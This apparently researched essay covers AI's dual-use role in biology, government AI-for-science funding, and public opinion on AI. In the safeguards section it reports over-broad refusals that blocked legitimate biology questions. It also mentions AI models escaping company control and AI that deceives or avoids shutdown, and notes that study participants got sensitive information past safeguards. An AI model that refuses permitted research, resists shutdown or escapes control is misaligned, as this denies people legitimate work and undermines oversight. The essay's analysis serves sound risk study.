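The risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon comes from the same skill in biology that AI companies present as its main benefit. This risk differs from AI's electricity use, which occurs whatever people do with it. OpenAI and Anthropic now often announce the biological benefit and risk together.

### Two messages in the same announcements

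OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) opens with the prospect of faster drug discovery, better vaccines and treatments for rare diseases. In the next paragraph, OpenAI warned that the same abilities could help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats, or help highly skilled people make weapons. It expected its coming models to reach a level it calls "High", at which a model could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training. It promised not to release such a model until it was confident it had reduced the risk enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company thought this would take "near perfection".

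A month earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic had announced stricter safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4, in *Activating ASL3 protections*, although it had not yet determined that the model needed them. The safeguards included automatic filters to block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing the model. Anthropic accepted that the filters would sometimes affect legitimate questions.

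A year later both messages were stronger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* introduced one model in two versions, Fable for everyone and Mythos, with some safeguards removed, for vetted users. Anthropic reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to do parts of drug design about ten times as fast. It also wrote that such models pose "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". In the technical report, Anthropic judged that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but fell short of the next tier, which concerns new ones. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Three weeks after the launch, it released an app for researchers, described in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026).

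OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) likewise promoted GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for biology and drug discovery, then immediately warned about "the same capabilities". In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 had designed bound their targets, and that the model was more capable in weapons tests than Mythos 5, though still below the next tier.

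### Why one skill serves both purposes

Promising cures is consistent with warning of biological weapons, because medical research can involve working with dangerous germs and toxins. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and adds that people who intend harm can disguise a dangerous request as ordinary research.

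Doctors deliver some gene therapies inside the shell of a simple virus. Anthropic asked its AI models to predict how genetic changes would affect the way that shell assembles. Its models, which had not been trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The company pointed out that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

The benefits and harms might come at different times. A new drug has to go through years of trials, which someone making a weapon would skip. A weapon-maker does need secrecy, as well as materials and equipment that a drug company can easily get. But AI that speeds up only the early laboratory work could still bring some of the danger years before most of the cures.

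### What uplift studies have found

In an uplift study, some people get an AI model and the internet, while others get only the internet. Both groups attempt harmless tasks that resemble parts of dangerous work. The usual measure is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so a ratio of 1 means AI made no difference.

Two studies from February 2026 tested novices with 2025 models and reached very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a physical laboratory, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave them tasks on a computer.

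| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Tasks | Five kinds of laboratory work | Eight sets of questions and computer tasks |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main result | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

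The main laboratory result is weak evidence in either direction, because only nine people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated a ratio of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so AI probably helped a little. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without, but both figures were much too high.

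In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The models alone often beat the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to use them effectively. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

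Both results can be right, since answering a question about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. Hong and colleagues' participants found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody. The researchers also suggest that novices may not know enough to notice when a model is wrong. The gap between answering and doing may narrow. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed a way for Claude to operate laboratory equipment directly, and today's models are far better than those in either study. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

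There is less evidence about experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on a test of virology troubleshooting, while virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1%. That shows the model can answer difficult questions, but not how much a virologist would gain by using it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in a planning exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI specialists, but gave no figures in its announcement. In an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, MCNAIR asked for more tests with people and for independent tests. The request is reasonable because Anthropic's closest judgment is whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, and trials with novices can't settle that.

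### New viruses from a narrow model

The biological result that caused the most alarm in 2026 came from a narrow system. In August, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll et al., 2026) reported new viruses whose entire genomes were written by AI. The Evo models that wrote them learned from DNA sequences roughly as a chatbot learns from text. The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people.

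The team started from a well-known virus that attacks the bacterium *E. coli*. The researchers made nearly 300 of the models' designs, and 16 worked, according to CAS, a scientific information service. A mixture of the 16 overcame *E. coli* that had become resistant to the original virus, which a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not do. Doctors might one day use such mixtures against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. People still did much of the work. In Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), the researchers explained that the model produced thousands of candidates and that Samuel King, a graduate student, built a method for choosing which to make.

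Anyone can download Evo 2 for free. Brian Hie, who leads the research, accepted that somebody could misuse a modified version. But he argued that natural germs are a greater danger because they are easier to obtain and produce, and that such tools will also help defend against them. This is a good argument about the present model, but it weakens as models improve. Hie added that developers can build safety checks into AI, while evolution has none, but this is less reassuring when users can download and alter the model.

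Four days after the paper appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the viruses in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg. He wrote that such work, in the wrong hands, could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. He also cited AI models that had escaped their companies' control, and asked all three to pause AI development.

Sanders did not mention that the viruses infect only bacteria, or that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not made them. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, developed Evo 2 with the chipmaker Nvidia and several universities, according to the institute's *Evo 2*. A pause at the three companies would therefore not have prevented the work. Supporters of general AI make a similar mistake with AlphaFold when they credit a narrow program's success to a different kind of system. The incidents in which companies lost control of their models are much better evidence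 for Sanders's request.

### Three readings of the warnings

The companies may mean what they say. Anthropic calls biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, yet it has kept its best public model away from professional biologists, who would pay to use it. That is stronger evidence of sincerity than any statement. Its warnings also vary by model. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop biological weapons. Anthropic could still be sincere and wrong, and it is largely judging its own products. If the warnings are right, they are a good reason for safeguards, but they also mean that anyone justifying the model must show a greater benefit.

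A more cynical view is that warnings help companies sell their models, because a model dangerous enough to need guarding sounds worth buying. OpenAI ended its 2025 warning by predicting that safety and security businesses would "pencil out for investors". Strict safeguards may also favour large companies, which can afford them more easily, and vetting lets a company decide which laboratories get the best tools. Mowshowitz suggests in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's limits on using Fable to develop rival models might be partly meant to hold back competitors. He was not discussing the biology restrictions, which cost Anthropic business. A warning that helps a company can still be true, so independent tests of the models matter more than the companies' motives.

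Barnett thinks AI's usefulness and its danger have the same source, which would mean the world can only accept both or refuse both. Vaccines and gene therapy support him up to a point, because they require some of the same skills as biological weapons. But even if nobody can separate the helpful knowledge from the harmful, developers can choose a less dangerous tool, leave out some of the training data or restrict who uses the model.

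### Ways of separating the benefit from the risk

Critics who offer narrow AI as the safe alternative face a problem, because narrow tools are safer only if their task is safe. A program that reads mammograms can't help anyone design a virus, but Evo 2, which is just as narrow, might. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* from NTI, a non-profit that works to prevent catastrophic attacks, reported that specialised models for proteins and genomes were still improving.

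Still, Evo 2 can't teach a beginner how to work in a laboratory or plan a project. A general model can do both, and Claude can already run specialised protein tools by itself. People worry more about the two kinds of model being used together than about either alone, and a freely available narrow model becomes more dangerous as general models improve.

Developers can also filter the training data. According to Particle.news' *AI Designs Functional Bacteriophage Genomes That Kill E. Coli*, the Evo team said it had excluded viruses that infect humans. The model could still design viruses against bacteria, so in this case filtering removed some of the danger and kept the intended benefit. The same filtering would make a model less useful to researchers who want treatments for human viruses, and someone with the excluded data could train a downloaded copy on it.

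Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder for a general model. Without specific training, Anthropic's models predicted how a viral shell assembles, apparently by reasoning from their wider knowledge of biology. Leaving out a few dangerous papers might not prevent this, but leaving out most of biology would also rule out the promised cures.

Restricted access leaves the knowledge in the model but limits who can use it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working on ways to give vetted institutions its most helpful models, and in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* it offered trusted developers sponsored access for work such as detecting outbreaks early. Restricting access can work only while the vetting is sound and nobody steals the model or releases an equally capable one for download.

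Governments can add a safeguard outside the AI models by requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to check what their customers order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative called a bill before Congress the first serious bipartisan attempt to make these checks compulsory in the United States. The checks apply whether a design came from a chatbot, a specialized program or a person.

### What safeguards cost researchers

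These precautions also hinder legitimate scientists. Under the early restrictions on Fable 5 that Pierson described, most questions about biology and chemistry went to a weaker model. Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic said it had chosen broad restrictions because waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

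In August the company reported that it had cut these diversions by about 85%. The change mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a blood test means, and doctors with clinical ones. Fable still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that it was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. In *Expanding support for scientists*, the company also told biologists and chemists that they would be limited to its weaker Opus models for now.

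Anthropic's answer is a Life Sciences Verification Program, set up with the US government, which lets approved researchers use Mythos. In September it was open only to some American organisations. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had expanded the program and kept its strong biology safeguards on the public version. Vetting is a sensible compromise, but it suits large, established institutions best. A small laboratory in a poor country may have an equally good use for the model but find it much harder to prove.

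OpenAI has tried to avoid blocking legitimate research by restricting some users more than others. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra said that the model could refuse a wider range of requests from people flagged as potentially high-risk, while refusing fewer harmless requests overall. How well this protects researchers depends on how often OpenAI flags the wrong people.

### Evidence that would show whether they can be separated

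*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measures a biology assistant's usefulness and risk together, which is better than only counting refusals because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. A trial could do this with two sets of harmless tasks, one typical of drug research and the other standing in for dangerous work. Some participants would use only the internet, some a model with safeguards, and some the same model without them.

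If their success rates are N, S and U, the share of the model's help that survives the safeguards is

(S − N) / (U − N).

Suppose the rate on the drug tasks is 20% at baseline, 45% with safeguards and 50% without them. The safeguarded model then keeps 25/30, or 83%, of the benefit. If the corresponding rates on the other tasks are 5%, 6% and 15%, it keeps only a tenth of the added risk, so the benefit and the risk are largely separable. If it kept half of each, the safeguards would only be making the model worse at biology, as Barnett would expect.

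The trial would need experts as well as novices, and many more participants than earlier trials had. If about 6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would need fewer if they chose easier tasks or scored partial progress. Independent testers should run the trial and publish the results whatever they are, leaving out dangerous details.

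Data filtering and vetted access need their own tests. Developers could train two copies of a model, one without the most dangerous data, and compare how useful each is to scientists. A trusted outside team would then measure, under secure conditions, how much effort it takes to restore the missing ability. For vetted access, testers could apply with false credentials while genuine researchers from small and foreign laboratories applied as themselves. A good scheme would turn away nearly all the impostors and admit most of the researchers within a few weeks.

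## How governments use AI for science in their strategies and funding

The European Union, Britain and the United States each announced an AI-for-science programme within a seven-week period in autumn 2025. Their officials justified the programmes with many of the same examples that AI companies use, including AlphaFold, fusion and cures for cancer. Governments publish at least part of their budgets, so outsiders can check whether money raised in the name of science goes to science or to general AI.

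### Three programmes and their reasons

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he told the Department of Energy to build a platform linking federal supercomputers, datasets and robotic laboratories. Researchers will use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. Trump compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and wrote of a race for "global technology dominance" in AI. The order lists biotechnology and fusion among its priority fields but mentions no disease or past breakthrough. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave familiar examples when he told reporters that the models would cover "everything from protein folding to fusion plasma dynamics", according to Briefly's *Trump unveils new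 AI 'Genesis Mission.' Here's what to know*.

The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. Eroom's law, by contrast, describes a long decline in the productivity of drug research.

Britain's plan is much smaller but has a more exact target. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) promises up to £137 million. Its first "mission" is that by 2030, researchers should be able to develop a trial-ready drug within 100 days. If they met this target and nothing else changed, a typical drug would reach patients about five years sooner. The government also plans to speed up trials, but gives less detail on how.

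The British strategy is also the most careful about AlphaFold. It describes the program as "a singular achievement" and explains that materials science and neuroscience have no equivalent because they lack a dataset like the Protein Data Bank. Critics of the science justification make the same point, but the strategy uses it as a reason to fund new datasets.

The European Commission also used AlphaFold as its first example in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025). It credited the European Molecular Biology Laboratory with providing the data, although laboratories around the world had contributed structures. The strategy's main project is RAISE, a "virtual institute" that pools researchers, data and computing. The Commission launched the pilot in Copenhagen that November. EUbusiness reported that the hoped-for results included better cancer treatments and better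 predictions of earthquake damage. China started a national programme in 2023 and, according to the Commission, now leads the world in scientific papers that use AI.

| | Genesis Mission (US) | AI for Science Strategy (UK) | RAISE pilot (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | More than $5 billion in federal commitments | Up to £137 million | €108 million, plus up to €600 million for computing |
| Company partners | 24 early signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia | Unilever co-founded a robotic laboratory in Liverpool; Isomorphic Labs named as a national strength | Commission is asking companies for pledges |
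| Position in late 2026 | 297 projects; first supercomputer running | Money now part of the main research funder's AI plan | Pilot under way; report due by the end of 2027 |

### Checking the totals

The United States announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission in July 2026, in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*. About 30% of it is military, according to the breakdown in GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*. The defence department expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 financial year and over $1.3 billion in 2027. One of the mission's aims is to design nuclear weapons faster.

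Trump's order provided no money and told agencies to use "available appropriations". For 2027, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the energy department's AI and quantum office. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow the department about $468 million for Genesis work, but Congress had not agreed on a final figure as of late November. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding".

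Some of Britain's AI funding figures overlap, so adding them up would count the same money twice. The £137 million came from a £2 billion government plan for AI, and it is also part of the £1.6 billion that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, will spend on AI between 2026 and 2030. UKRI labels the £137 million as previously announced. Government Transformation's *UKRI unveils £1.6bn AI strategy to drive research breakthroughs* calls the £1.6 billion UKRI's largest targeted investment.

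None of these programmes could pay for general AI. The Genesis commitment covers more than one year and is still less than 1% of the $540 billion that Javorsky cites for private AI spending in 2026.

### What the money buys

The table sorts the main identifiable sums by purpose. They cover different periods, and some come from related programmes, so they don't add up to the budgets above.

| | US | UK | EU |
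|---|---|---|---|
| Data and laboratories | About $560 million from the National Science Foundation | £38 million for drug-binding data and a preclinical research hub | Part of the €108 million |
| Specialised models and research projects | $293 million call for projects | Part of the £137 million | Part of the €108 million |
| Computing | $1 billion deal for two supercomputers | £1 billion expansion of public AI computing | Up to €600 million |
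| General-purpose models | Part of $2.5 billion in contributions from companies and other partners | Government will "explore" access; no sum given | €70 million to develop large models |

Most of the public money with a clear purpose pays for science or for computers. The National Science Foundation's share includes $380 million for 20 automated laboratories. The Department of Energy's projects address specific problems. One aims to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in 24 hours, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, and companies lead 19.

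Computing is harder to classify, because the same chips can train a model of materials or a chatbot. The early British allocations favour scientific models. The government offered time on its supercomputers specifically for "state-of-the-art narrow models", and the winners included a Cambridge team that models materials. An Oxford group received 10,000 processor-hours for work on cancer vaccines.

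The American programme gets general-purpose models mainly as gifts. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in commitments from its partners, including computing credits, cloud services, access to AI models and some direct funding. By November the total was $2.5 billion, more than eight times the value of the department's main call for projects. The published totals don't separate supercomputer time from chatbot subscriptions, or show whether companies valued their contributions at list price.

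The EU is more open about paying for general AI. One of RAISE's two stated purposes is to advance AI itself. The Commission has separately committed €70 million to large models that handle several kinds of data, though this is far less than the leading companies spend.

Trump's order refers to AI and never mentions superintelligence. A year later, the energy department described the order as an effort to harness "Super Intelligence (SI)", and it now uses that term for its supercomputer and for the grid simulations. Simulating a grid doesn't require superintelligence, but if the simulations work, the public will hear that superintelligence did it. That would be a clearer case of misplaced credit than any of Javorsky's examples.

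### Cancer as an argument for data centres

Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary and a former software executive, has repeatedly mentioned cancer when defending AI. "I think we should all stop calling them data centers," he said in August 2025 while discussing a $3 billion data centre planned near Fargo, North Dakota. "We're manufacturing intelligence." He listed curing cancer first among the benefits, according to WDAY Radio's *U.S. Interior Secretary Burgum talks AI calling it an ‘opportunity’*. That December he said AI is "not only gonna cure cancer" but will also eliminate drudgery, in remarks that Gizmodo transcribed. In May 2026 he told Fox Business that the country needs data centres for cancer research, defence and education, and warned of propaganda against building them (*Interior Secretary Burgum*, Fox Business, 2026).

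His most revealing speech was to an oil industry conference in North Dakota. "What is AI going to do for me? Well, how about cure cancer?" he said, according to News From The States. As evidence, he cited the Mayo Clinic feeding patients' pancreas scans into an AI system. He also presented AI and data centres as a source of demand for the industry's energy. But reading scans is a typical job for narrow AI, and it needs only a tiny fraction of the electricity that the oil producers hoped to supply.

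In October 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said AI could help turn most cancers, many of them now "ultimate death sentences", into "manageable conditions". His comments accompanied a $1 billion deal with the chipmaker AMD for two government supercomputers, Lux and Discovery. Roytburg (2025), in *The U.S. just bet $1 billion that AI supercomputers can turn most*, gives the timeframe as eight years, or until late 2033. The cancer scientist Trey Ideker told Fortune that AI and big data could "absolutely" make major progress against cancer by then, but that AI alone would not solve it.

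Wright has the better argument, because cancer researchers can apply to use a public supercomputer. Burgum was mostly defending commercial data centres, whose owners have no duty to run anything medical. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), also invoked patients in his *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission*, but he was announcing medical research.

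These remarks defend buildings, power supplies and computers. They don't show that officials cite cures to argue against rules for AI models, although Burgum's warning about propaganda comes close to treating opponents of data centres as opponents of cancer research. The clearest link between science and lighter regulation is in the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. The exemption would cover a program like AlphaFold if its makers used it only for research, but not a chatbot on general sale. The Commission plans to review how the exemption affects companies that grow out of university research, and the review could lead to a wider exemption.

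### The case for public programmes

The best argument for these programmes is that companies have little reason to create the next Protein Data Bank, because a good archive takes decades to build and rivals can use it too. Britain plans to pay for new datasets, collect the negative results that scientists seldom publish, and organise contests modelled on CASP. These conditions made AlphaFold possible. Gil also told Wilkinson that getting existing American data ready for AI will take a "huge amount of effort".

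The British government says that a lack of computing power often holds back scientists outside the largest companies, and it will let one drug project at a time use about 80% of a national supercomputer for two weeks. The European Commission also supports shared computing because the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% in the United States. It warns that researchers who can't get public computing turn to private providers and become dependent on them.

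Genesis may create the same dependence. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists direct rivals, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or AMD and Nvidia, so no single company controls the supply. The department also promised that its products would be "architecture-agnostic", which should let researchers change hardware. Changing the AI model may be harder, because a laboratory that builds its methods around one company's agents will have to retest those methods whenever the company withdraws or alters the model, and may not be able to repeat its old results.

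### Research budgets

Critics of Genesis also object that the administration announced it while cutting funding for other science. *Trump Launches AI-Powered "Genesis Mission" to Revolutionize American Scientific Discovery* contrasts Genesis with the Apollo programme, during which NASA's annual budget rose from $500 million to $5.2 billion in six years. Genesis began with existing supercomputers and budgets, after the administration had cut billions of dollars from research.

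In its 2026 budget request, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's funding by 57%, or about $5 billion a year, and the NIH's by about 40%. The proposed annual cut to the foundation alone was about as large as the entire Genesis commitment. Congress refused most of these cuts, so Genesis has not replaced ordinary research.

The Genesis Mission could still take money from other fields. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil disputed claims that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. The Senate's $468 million is roughly 6% of the 2026 budget of the department's Office of Science, which was about $8.4 billion. A cut of that size would be bearable if spread evenly, but very damaging if it fell on one or two fields. Europe faces a similar choice, because the Commission wants to double its yearly spending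 on AI in science by 2028, from about €700 million in 2025. Unless its total research budget grows, the extra €700 million will have to come from other research.

### Records that would decide between the two descriptions

Trump's order requires a yearly report on the mission's "measurable scientific advances", with the first due by 24 November 2026. The report goes to the president, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it, though releasing it in full would cost almost nothing. The department's public fact sheet from that day leads with the number of projects, institutions and partners.

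The department should also publish what each company gave, how the company valued it and how researchers used it. The money is going to science if researchers mostly use the supercomputers and build models that other scientists can download. But if they mostly use free chatbots, and then spend their grants on subscriptions when the free access ends, the mission will have been a way of finding customers for general AI.

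An outside auditor could settle the argument about diverted funds by comparing grants in each field for the three years before and after the launch. The auditor would need to identify old projects that had only acquired an AI label. The British government could make its 100-day target testable by defining now when the 100 days begin and what counts as "trial-ready", then reporting how many of the resulting drugs pass phase 1. The Commission plans to count papers, models, datasets and start-ups, all of which can increase without any important discovery. It would learn more by tracking how often outside laboratories reuse the datasets it paid for.

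Assessing Burgum's argument requires a different record. Developers who cite cancer when they ask for land and electricity could report each year what share of a data centre's computing went to medical research.

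## What the public thinks of AI for science and of general AI

Company leaders and officials who promise cures are appealing to the use of AI that Americans like best. Most Americans expect AI to help medical research, but far more are worried about AI in general than excited by it, and most oppose a new data centre near their homes. Many people therefore accept the scientific benefits used to justify building general AI but still reject the conclusion that it should be built.

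### Medical uses and AI in general

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 American adults for its *American Trends Panel W173* (2025). Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew also asked 2,505 of them how much of a role AI should play in developing new medicines. Of these, 31% wanted AI to play a big role, 35% a small role and 18% no role. Support was slightly higher for using AI in weather forecasting, with 35% wanting a big role, 39% a small role and 12% no role.

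A year later, the general mood had hardly changed. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026). In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 40% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, and 16% expected it to be positive. In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

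The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) gives the clearest comparison, because it covers AI's effect on the country as a whole and on 13 areas. The researchers asked about seven of the areas in February and March 2026, and about the other six in a summer survey of 1,320 US citizens. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm. Privacy, children's safety online and jobs came out worst.

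Other polls also find pessimism about AI in general. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites a recent Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll of all adults, 44% expected AI to do more harm than good and 38% expected the opposite.

| Survey | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
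|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Role for AI in developing medicines | 66% (big or small role) | 18% (no role) |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Role for AI in forecasting weather | 74% (big or small role) | 12% (no role) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | AI's effect on medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Is curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI? | 83% | 8% |
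| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 9% | 52% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | AI's effect on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI's effect on the United States over 10 years | 18% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | More good or more harm? | 38% | 44% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Develop expert-level AI under current conditions? | 17% | 57% |
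| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Develop superhuman AI under current conditions? | 16% | 64% |

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that general concern about AI is higher in the United States than in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited. British people also like medical uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 adults in Britain in the winter of 2022–23, and nearly nine in ten saw AI that assesses cancer risk as beneficial. That question was about one use of AI, so it can't show whether Britain has the same gap between views of medical AI and views of AI in general.

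### How much of the gap comes from wording

Some of the gap comes from how pollsters count answers. Pew's 66% for medicines includes people who wanted AI to play only a small role, while its question about daily life offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", that counts for neither side. The negative answers are easier to compare. Eighteen per cent wanted no AI in drug development and 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, a gap of 32 points, compared with 56 points between the positive answers.

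Asking about "daily life" may also produce gloomier answers than asking about progress. The sociologist Jason Jones has asked Americans every day since April 2024 whether they support the further development of AI, and had 8,551 respondents by the end of May 2026 (Jones 2024, *Support for AI Development*). *Americans' Support for AI Development* analyzed the first 4,067 answers and found modest support that grew over a year. Pew's measure did not improve in that time. Older surveys that asked about development were fairly positive too. *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* reports that in March 2020 most Americans supported AI development, and that support for using AI to diagnose diseases was widespread.

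Wording probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though, because Annenberg asked in both cases whether AI's effect would be positive or negative. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 41 points for medical research, while negative answers led by 21 points for the country as a whole. The phrase "medical research and discoveries" may have made answers a little more positive, since most people assume a medical discovery is a good thing.

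Even in medicine, people approve of AI less when it is more directly involved in a patient's care. Pew asked people how they would feel if a doctor offered them a promising treatment and they later learned that AI had recommended it. Forty-five per cent said they would feel worse about the doctor's advice, and 13% said they would feel better.

Pew and Annenberg also didn't ask people to choose between narrow and general AI. Someone who wants AI to develop medicines might be thinking of AlphaFold, ChatGPT or no particular system. The survey results therefore don't show that the public shares Aguirre's preference for tools.

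### Opinions on building superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which opposes the race to superintelligence, sponsored a more direct survey. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It described "expert-level AI", which is close to AGI, and "superhuman AI", which is close to superintelligence, and asked about the benefits and risks of each.

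In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 83% of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, making it the most popular reason. Yet 57% thought that companies should never develop such AI, or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. The two figures add up to 140%, so at least 40% of respondents must accept curing diseases as a good reason to build expert-level AI and still not want companies to build it under current conditions.

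Bigger promises were less popular. Only 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to go ahead with superhuman AI. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% wanted developers to wait for proof of safety or never build it, while only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

The institute's title makes the public sound keener on a ban than it is. Only 17% said nobody should ever build expert-level AI, and 30% said the same of superhuman AI. Waiting for proof of safety is also an easy answer, because respondents didn't have to say what would count as proof or how long they would wait. Before answering, they read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which probably encouraged caution, though the text also mentioned the arguments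 on both sides.

The survey also found that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those with the highest scores on a quiz, 91% liked the idea of curing diseases with expert-level AI, but 71% wanted to wait or never build it, compared with 45% of those with the lowest scores. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and try to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured awareness of the dangers.

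An earlier survey found opinion more evenly divided. In June 2018, 31% of 2,000 American adults supported developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person, and 27% opposed it. The sponsor, the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), described support for developing AI as mixed. The survey didn't offer the option of waiting until the technology was safe, so we can't tell from the two surveys how much opinion has changed.

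### Experiments with good news about AI

To test whether a scientific success makes people trust AI companies more, researchers can give randomly chosen groups different things to read. Polls can't show this. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) used this method in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, giving 2,142 Americans good news about AI and the environment, bad news, or nothing to read. The good news was mostly about saving energy in buildings, a typical use of narrow AI.

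People who read it became much more optimistic about AI's effect on the environment, by about 21 points on a scale from −100 to 100. They also became 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot like ChatGPT, even though such chatbots don't control heating. This is some of the best evidence for Javorsky's complaint that general AI gets credit for what narrow tools do. The evidence is still weak, because the researchers tested many outcomes and a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in 50.

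The good news did not make people more hopeful about AI's effect on humanity, and any drop in support for regulating AI companies was too small to distinguish from chance. The bad news lowered expectations for humanity by about 11 points and raised support for regulation by 5. But the bad news was about AI in general and the good news was mostly about buildings, so the comparison isn't quite fair. It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

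Short positive messages can also raise support. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read that AI brings social progress supported it more than people who read a warning about opening Pandora's box. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for "socially good" AI, which is much easier to support than an AI company.

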